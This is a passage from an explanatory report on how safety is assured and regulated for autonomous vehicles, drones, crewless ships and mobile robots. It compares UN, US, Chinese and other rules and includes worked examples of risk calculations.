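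Regulators face a related difficulty because goal-setting methods have no objective pass mark. McDermid and colleagues criticise other frameworks for this and concede that their own is not precise about how much evidence is enough. One company might therefore support a claim with 100 trials and another with 1,000, and both could say they had followed SACE.

The alternative is a fixed list of measures for each level of risk. Adler and Klaes doubt that this would work for learned software. Their objection is convincing for a new kind of machine, but less so for familiar behaviour. Regulators know what a car should do at a stopped school bus, and could set a minimum number of tests of that behaviour without waiting for agreement on everything else.

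A long case can also hide a weak link. Suppose the main claim depends on 50 pieces of evidence, and each is 99% likely to be sound. If their flaws are independent, the chance that all 50 are sound is

0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.61.

A reviewer could therefore be nearly certain of every page and still have good reason to doubt the conclusion. Real cases are usually stronger than this because they include some overlapping evidence, but they also reuse documents, which can make them weaker. In SACE's pattern for hazardous scenarios, the same analysis report supports both the claim that the team examined every decision correctly and the claim that it considered the surroundings adequately, so an error in that report would weaken both claims.

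SACE partly addresses this problem with patterns that mark where developers must separately justify their confidence, for example in the completeness of the hazard list. Reviewers can start with those points instead of reading from the first page. They should also read the cited documents, because the support for a claim that cites a "validation report" depends on what the report contains.

The hardest problem is to say how confident anyone should be in the conclusion, especially when the machine relies on learned software. Suppose the shuttle's software misses 10 of 10,000 pedestrians in a test, or 0.1%. On the real route, 2% of pedestrians are of kinds that the test did not include, such as people carrying large umbrellas, and the software misses one in ten of them. The true rate is

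0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 10% ≈ 0.3%,

three times the measured one. Ten times as many test images of the same kind would make the 0.1% more precise but no closer to the truth. The difference comes from how well the test represents the route, and the developers can only estimate that.

Burton and McDermid's principles call for the developer to analyse such sources of uncertainty and estimate the resulting risk. That is more honest than reporting the 0.1% alone, but the estimate still depends on judgement about pedestrians nobody has photographed. *ACCESS* proposes moving some of the assurance work into operation, where the machine encounters the real mixture. The shuttle company could have staff review a random sample of its video every week and count the people the software missed. Until it has enough results, it can record the doubt in the safety case as a counter-argument not yet defeated,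 and keep the shuttles slow enough that a pedestrian the software misses would survive being hit.

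## What do regulators now require on roads, at sea, in the air and in factories?

Regulators have taken different approaches to the safety of autonomous systems. The UN's new rules for automated driving rely on audits and a safety case. The United States is working on standard tests of driving behaviour, and China requires both a safety dossier and tests. Drone authorities use tables to score each operation, the code for crewless ships relies on a risk assessment, and European machinery law ranks protective measures in a fixed order.

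### The UN rules for automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the UN forum that sets common technical rules for vehicles adopted rules for self-driving cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles. The rules took about ten years to write, according to *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a summary of the draft by the law firm Sidley. A manufacturer has to argue from evidence that its vehicle is safe enough for the market, rather than meet a single performance figure. In *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a record of the negotiations from UNECE, the UN commission that hosts the forum, a co-chair of the drafting group explained that the rules deliberately rely more on a safety management system, a safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

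The safety management system is a set of procedures for finding and controlling risk throughout the vehicle's life, and it is subject to audit. If engineers retrain the shuttle's perception software, for example, an auditor might ask who checks that the new version still recognises wheelchairs and who can stop its release. The manufacturer also submits a safety case. It tests the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads, as UNECE's *ADS* (2026) sets out. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that simulation tools must meet credibility criteria and each vehicle must carry a recorder for safety-relevant data. After launch, the manufacturer must keep monitoring the vehicles and reporting on their performance.

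The vehicle must drive at least as safely as a competent and careful human driver. UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a proposed clarification, uses this driver as a general point of comparison. Manufacturers explain how they apply the comparison, and no approach counts as better than another.

That leaves a lot open to interpretation. Suppose the shuttle is travelling at 40 km/h when a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead. With hard braking, a driver who reacts in one second stops in about 21 metres, while one who takes 1.5 seconds needs 27. A shuttle that hits this pedestrian does worse than the first driver but no worse than the second, and both drivers could be considered competent. Another manufacturer might compare crash rates instead of modelling a driver. The approval authority has to judge whether the chosen comparison is reasonable.

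### Two legal forms and two dates

The forum adopted the rules in two legal forms because its members approve vehicles in different ways. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement, in which a government authority approves a type of vehicle and other parties recognise the approval. Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), the forum's vote under the 1998 agreement establishes a global regulation, and each party should then begin to incorporate some or all of it into national law. A party that cannot do so has to tell the forum why.

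UN News expected the rules to enter into force about a month after the vote, but the formal treaty notice from the United Nations (2026) gives a later date for Regulation 185. The parties have six months from the notice's release on 30 July to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will count as adopted and enter into force at the end of January 2027. The global regulation has existed since June, but manufacturers don't have to follow it until a country writes it into its own rules.

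Under mutual recognition, the first authority to approve a vehicle has a great deal of influence. During the negotiations, Switzerland asked whether a clause on the competence of approval authorities also applied to those that receive an approval from elsewhere. Britain replied that it applied only to those that grant one. A country with little expertise in automated driving may therefore admit vehicles based on another country's reading of a long safety case. The UN is writing guidance to help authorities interpret such cases in the same way. UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation and UN* (2026) schedules the guidance for possible adoption in March 2027, after Regulation 185 is due to take effect.

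### What the UN left for a second phase

The rules cover the company that makes the vehicle and the years after release, as well as the vehicle itself. They cover less of the vehicle's surroundings. Negotiators have put off some subjects to a second phase, with drafts due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a site that summarises the UN's working papers. These subjects include remote assistance, priority vehicles such as ambulances, and end-to-end AI, in which a single model does the whole driving task. In the meantime, a driverless car must still obey traffic law, so it must give way to an ambulance wherever human drivers must.

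The imaginary shuttle depends on remote assistance because it cannot resume after a stop without its operator's permission. A British paper distinguishes four kinds of remote support: switching the system off, watching over a fleet, supplying information while the software drives, and driving from a distance. It suggests possible new requirements for what a vehicle does when expected support does not arrive. A good test of any such requirement would be a power cut that leaves a hundred shuttles waiting for three operators.

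Negotiators have also postponed deciding how to treat cases in which the choice of stopping place may have contributed to a collision before the vehicle moved again. They removed provisions on that choice from the draft guidance on failures to reach a safe state. Until they return to the issue, a shuttle that stops just beyond a bend may count as having reached a safe state, even if a van then runs into it.

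The rules cover the people who use the vehicle, but Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and a European road-safety group want them tightened. They have proposed that a system handing control back to a person should do so gradually, and take control again if the person is not driving safely. They would also require the person to be physically able to reach the controls. In their papers, they point out that the current text could be misread as requiring the system to start handing over control whenever a user asks, even if the user is not ready.

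Britain found a more basic problem in the text of Regulation 185. Some requirements have no provisions for assessing them, and some assessment provisions don't correspond to any requirement. An authority could therefore have to enforce a requirement without an agreed way to check whether it has been met.

Monitoring in service may eventually fill some of these gaps, if it can detect danger before a crash. The European Commission tested possible warning measures on a set of driving records with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, a ranking based on distance to the vehicle ahead would rate the crash as more dangerous 88.3% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This measure is useful for rear-end collisions, but it would not help with the shuttle that blocked ambulances, because that involved no close following. Separating crashes from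 normal driving is also easier than predicting crashes.

The international motoring federation (FIA) welcomed the rules, but its *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) calls them the beginning of an evolving framework and not a definitive validation of the technology. That seems about right, given the subjects that were postponed.

### The United States

The UN's duty to present a convincing argument is hard to copy in American law. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) explains that a federal vehicle safety standard must be practicable, meet a need for safety and use objective terms. The United States nevertheless voted for the global regulation in June, but has not yet decided how much of it to adopt.

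On 10 March 2026, NHTSA began work on its own performance requirements for automated driving. Agency head Jonathan Morrison described the plan in an interview in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). The agency wants to identify "behavioral competencies", the things a driverless car must be able to do, and devise a test for each. Officials hope to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029.

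Until then, no federal standard sets out how a driverless car should behave in traffic. The existing standards cover equipment such as brakes and mirrors, and NHTSA is revising them for vehicles without manual controls. In June it proposed no longer requiring a brake pedal in these vehicles, though they would still have to meet the same braking performance. The agency deals with bad driving mainly after it happens. Companies reported 517 crashes involving automated driving systems from June to the end of 2025. By July 2026, the agency's follow-up with companies, which also covers driver-assistance systems, had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls.

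In the United States, NHTSA does judge case by case when it exempts vehicles from the equipment standards. It used to fix an exemption's conditions, if it set any, for the life of the vehicle. It now issues an operating authorisation that matches what the vehicle can currently do, and can widen or otherwise change it later. Fischer (2026) reports in *Green Lights and Red Flags* that on 30 July NHTSA allowed Zoox to deploy up to 2,500 robotaxis a year for two years under this arrangement. The authorisation works much like an enforceable operating domain, but it applies only to vehicles that need an exemption.

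The agency has looked furthest beyond the individual vehicle in its approach to emergency services. In a letter to developers on 8 July, NHTSA (2026) reported "a clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other first responders. Some had driven into active emergency scenes or blocked ambulances, and others had failed to respond to flares, smoke or traffic cones. NHTSA calls this a functional insufficiency, the term that ISO 21448 uses for harm without a fault, and rejects the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases". It thus accepts that a vehicle can be dangerous without hitting anyone, which is close to Koopman and Widen's wider definition of a loss.

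The letter has little legal force of its own. Fischer notes that it names no company and sets no performance standard. It called developers to meetings and warned that NHTSA would use its existing enforcement powers against those who did not act. A bill from California congressman Kevin Mullin would go much further, requiring each operator to have a hotline that answers emergency crews within 30 seconds. It would also let authorities close an area to automated vehicles for up to 72 hours, and the vehicles would have two minutes to comply.

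In two minutes the shuttle can drive about 1.3 kilometres, a third of its route, so it could usually get clear of a fire if it received the notice. If the fire has brought down the phone network, the shuttle may not receive the notice and may obstruct the road, so the rule would need a fallback for vehicles that are out of contact.

Another gap concerns remote staff. An investigation by the US senator Markey (2026) found that companies' policies and qualifications for them vary widely. NHTSA says its new guidance may include chapters on remote assistance, safety cases, safety management systems and emergency crews. The guidance will be voluntary, and the public can comment until at least July 2027. The transport secretary has separately asked Congress to make safety management systems mandatory, which would bring US rules closer to the UN's.

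### China

China published its first mandatory safety standard for self-driving cars and lorries on 30 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. It replaces a voluntary standard from 2024 and covers Level 3 automation, where a person must take over when prompted, and Level 4, where the system drives without human help within its operating domain.

SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*, a briefing for European companies, describes three layers of checks. Officials review the company's ability to manage safety, then audit a safety dossier for the vehicle, and a third party then runs tests in simulation, on a proving ground and on the road. Xiao and Ge (2026) report in *China Unveils First Mandatory Standards for L3, L4 Autonomous Driving* that the dossier must describe the system's functions and architecture, its risks, and the measures against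 them. A 17-page appendix explains how to compile it. Regulators can also periodically review the company's safety management.

The performance benchmark is a qualified, attentive driver. China Daily's *Safety rules for self-driving cars unveiled* (2026) explains that a Level 3 vehicle must also monitor whether the driver is ready to take over and, if the driver doesn't respond, manoeuvre itself into the safest possible state. This requirement addresses the weakness in the Tempe crash, where nothing in the car acted on the driver's inattention. According to TechNode, the standard also covers remote assistance, which the UN postponed.

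| | UN | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence on driving behaviour | Safety case, audits and three kinds of test | Crash reports and investigations; tests planned | Company review, safety dossier and third-party tests |
| Who decides | An approval authority, or each country's own process | The manufacturer certifies; NHTSA grants exemptions and enforces | The industry ministry, through type approval |
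| Benchmark | Competent and careful driver | None yet | Qualified, attentive driver |
| Remote assistance | Second phase | Voluntary guidance planned | Covered |
| Date | End of January 2027 for Regulation 185 | Planned by January 2029 | 1 July 2027 |

China's standard, as written, is the most demanding of the three because a manufacturer has to satisfy an auditor and also pass another party's tests. SESEC says the standard adds scenarios suited to Chinese traffic and distinguishes Levels 3 and 4 more clearly than the global regulation does. The standard has not yet been applied to a vehicle, so there is no evidence of how strict the auditors will be. Its main requirements concern the vehicle, its users and its manufacturer, and a shuttle company would still have to work out for itself how many ambulances its fleet delays.

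### Pass-or-fail tests or an argument?

Morrison argues for tests because a manufacturer should be able to "know with certainty" whether its vehicle complies. A company can then plan its investment, and a competitor cannot win approval by writing more persuasively. Enforcement is also simpler because, if a car fails to stop for a fire engine in the official test, the regulator does not have to find the flaw in a long written argument.

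The reason to require a safety argument is that no set of tests can cover everything that can happen on an open road. The shuttle and a motorway lorry have different sensors, tasks and surroundings, so a test that suits one may be of little use for the other. An argument can also cover things that a track test cannot, such as how the company handles a faulty update.

Certainty is harder to provide than it sounds when a vehicle's behaviour varies from run to run. Suppose a standard requires the shuttle to stop for a parked fire engine in ten runs out of ten. A vehicle that fails 2% of the time will pass on

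0.98¹⁰ ≈ 82%

of attempts, and one that fails 10% of the time will still pass on 35%. With 150 runs, the test would catch the first vehicle 95% of the time. It would also reject about 14% of the time a much better vehicle that fails only once in 1,000 runs. The regulator has to choose between these errors, and the manufacturer of a fairly good vehicle may not know which side of the line it will land on.

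Manufacturers can also train for a published test. If the fire engine always stands across the road behind four cones, the software may learn to stop for the cones rather than the fire engine. To test general ability instead, regulators can vary the scene and keep some versions secret, but manufacturers then cannot be certain in advance that they comply.

Two authorities can read the same safety case and disagree, and under the UN's system the more lenient one may decide for both. End-to-end AI makes this problem worse. According to a Japanese paper for the UN's second phase, outsiders have limited insight into how such a model reaches a decision, may be unable to reproduce its behaviour, and struggle to find the root cause of an accident. A safety case normally explains why a design will behave well, and much of that explanation is missing for these systems, whereas a test can be run without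 understanding the software.

The Netherlands has proposed relying even less on tests. Manufacturers would run an audited management system for AI that covers their data, training, verification and changes, and regulators would not need special tests for each product or a new approval for each updated model. Companies could then fix problems quickly, but a retrained network could also reach thousands of cars without anyone outside the company checking it first. That network could be faulty even if the company had followed a good process.

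Regulators can combine the two approaches. They can test behaviour that everyone can specify, such as keeping out of a fire scene, and rely on arguments for the rest, including whether the list of tests is long enough. China's layered checks work this way. A UN authority could do the same, since Regulation 185 already calls for track and road tests, but it would have to decide for itself how many failures to allow.

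### Drones

Aviation authorities have gone further than road regulators in turning risk into a score. Their Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) applies to drone operations that are too risky to carry out without permission but do not need the full certification required for an airliner. JARUS, an international group of national aviation authorities, issued version 2.5 in 2024. In 2025, the EU's aviation agency accepted that version as a way to comply with European drone rules, and Britain introduced its own form of it.

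SORA assesses an operation, not just a machine. Suppose the town's hospital wants to fly blood samples to a laboratory by drone. The drone is two metres across, flies at 25 metres per second beyond its operator's sight, and crosses suburbs with 2,000 people per square kilometre.

The first score rates the risk to people on the ground. It comes from a table that combines the drone's size and speed with the population density, and for this flight the ground risk class is 6. Each tenfold rise in density adds one to the class. The hospital can subtract one because most people are indoors, where a roof would protect them from a drone of this weight. It can subtract another because it has shown that the drone's parachute works, which brings the final class to 4.

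The second score is for the chance of meeting a crewed aircraft. It runs from ARC-a, where an encounter is very unlikely, to ARC-d. Low flights over a town outside controlled airspace normally start at ARC-c. A second table then combines the two scores into an assurance level from I to VI:

| Final ground risk class | ARC-a | ARC-b | ARC-c | ARC-d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or less | I | II | IV | VI |
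| 3 | II | II | IV | VI |
| 4 | III | III | IV | VI |
| 5 | IV | IV | IV | VI |
| 6 | V | V | V | VI |
| 7 | VI | VI | VI | VI |

The hospital's flight is assigned level IV. The parachute does not lower the level, because the air risk alone requires IV. If the hospital could show that crewed aircraft seldom use the route, the air risk would fall to ARC-b and the level to III, and the parachute would then matter. This may be hard to show if the hospital has a helicopter pad.

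The level determines how strictly the operator has to meet 17 safety objectives, which cover the drone's design and maintenance, the crew's training and the services the drone depends on. The operator's own declaration may be enough for the least demanding version of an objective. A stricter version needs supporting evidence, and the strictest needs a check by an independent party.

SORA also requires the operator to consider the area the drone could reach if it flew off out of control. This area normally extends as far as the drone could travel in three minutes, and never less than five kilometres. At 25 metres per second this drone would cover 4.5 kilometres, so the five-kilometre minimum applies. If a football stadium is within that distance, the hospital may need a stronger means of keeping the drone inside its planned flight area.

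This approach is broader than the road rules' view of a single trip, and any operator can follow the reasoning. But its classes are coarse, so a suburb with 600 people per square kilometre gets the same score as one with 4,900. It also counts few outcomes, mainly deaths on the ground and collisions with crewed aircraft. Each operation is assessed separately, so ten companies could each get permission to fly over the same street without anyone adding up the risk to residents.

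### Ships

Crewless ships have had to operate under rules that assume a crew. The International Maritime Organization's code for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (the MASS Code) addresses this by setting goals for each function of a cargo ship without prescribing the equipment. As of 2025, the organisation planned to adopt a voluntary version in May 2026 and gather experience with it. A mandatory code would follow by July 2030 and enter into force in January 2032.

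The code's central requirement is a risk assessment. The company must describe what the ship will do, who will control it at each stage, and the conditions it can handle, which the code calls the operational envelope. It must then identify the hazards of operating this way and show that it has dealt with them. This includes setting out what the ship will do if it leaves the envelope. A human master remains responsible for the ship but need not be on board.

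Stopping is at least as complicated at sea as on the shuttle's route. If a coastal cargo ship supervised by a crew on shore loses its connection for ten minutes while travelling at ten knots, it covers about three kilometres in that time. In open water it could slow down and hold its position. In a narrow channel with a strong current, a ship that stopped might drift onto the rocks or into the path of a ferry, so carrying on to the next anchorage could be safer. The assessment therefore needs a fallback for each part of the voyage, and it must cover the shore crew and the radio link as well as the ship.

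Since 1998 an international code has required many shipping companies to run an audited safety management system, so an assessment of a crewless ship can build on procedures that inspectors already know. Carmakers will now need such a system too, under the UN's rules.

The new code's weak point is its standard of proof. The country where the ship is registered decides whether the assessment is good enough, and goals such as "safe navigation" leave it a lot of discretion. The code also does not make trustworthy accident probabilities easier to find, the problem that Manzur Tirado and colleagues described. Two countries could accept quite different assessments of the same ship, and the crews of other vessels in the channel would have no say in either decision.

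### Factory and mobile robots

Engineers use the three-step method, a fixed order of protective measures, mostly in factories. It is straightforward to apply to a conventional robot arm. The designer reduces the arm's force where possible, puts a fence around it, and fits a switch that stops it when someone opens the gate.

A robot that shares its space with people has no fence, so the second step, guards and protective devices, has to depend on the situation. One common solution is to stop the arm before a person can reach it. The distance required is the sum of how far the person and the robot can move before the robot has stopped, plus a margin for error. Suppose the person walks at 1.6 metres per second, a usual assumption in safety standards, and the robot moves at one metre per second. It takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.4 to stop. With a margin of 0.2 metres for the sensor,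 the distance is

(1.6 × 0.5) + (1 × 0.1) + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.3 metres,

where the first 0.2 is the arm's braking distance.

The calculation depends on the walking speed it assumes. In a work yard like the one Adler and Klaes describe, where someone might cycle past at five metres per second, the same robot would need three metres of separation. A fence stops cyclists and pedestrians equally well, so its designer need not consider either.

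The method is even harder to apply to mobile robots because stopping can create a hazard. A robot that stops as designed to avoid hitting someone could block a fire exit and trap people inside. Designers are supposed to check for such side effects, but the maker of a mobile robot may not know where the exits are.

The EU's Machinery Regulation was adopted in 2023 and is due to apply from 20 January 2027. It requires a manufacturer's risk assessment to include hazards that could arise as a machine's behaviour develops after sale, if they are foreseeable when the machine goes on the market. An autonomous mobile machine must work in an enclosed area or be able to detect people and obstacles nearby. A supervisor must also be able to monitor it and stop it remotely.

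Most machine makers can certify their own products, but the regulation requires an outside body to assess safety functions that use machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". The phrase clearly covers a person detector that keeps learning in the factory. It is less clear whether the phrase covers a detector that stops learning before sale, although that detector can miss a person in unusual clothing just as easily. If manufacturers read the phrase narrowly, many learned safety functions could be sold without an outside assessment.

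The regulation covers more kinds of harm than most road rules, because designers have to consider the psychological stress of working alongside a machine as well as the risk of being hit. Whether it requires anyone to assess how a factory's machines interact depends on who puts them together. If one company combines 30 robots into a single system, that company counts as the manufacturer and has to assess how they interact. If a warehouse buys the same robots from three suppliers and runs them side by side, each supplier assesses only its own, and the employer is responsible under separate workplace law for identifying hazards the robots create together, such as blocking a fire exit when they queue.
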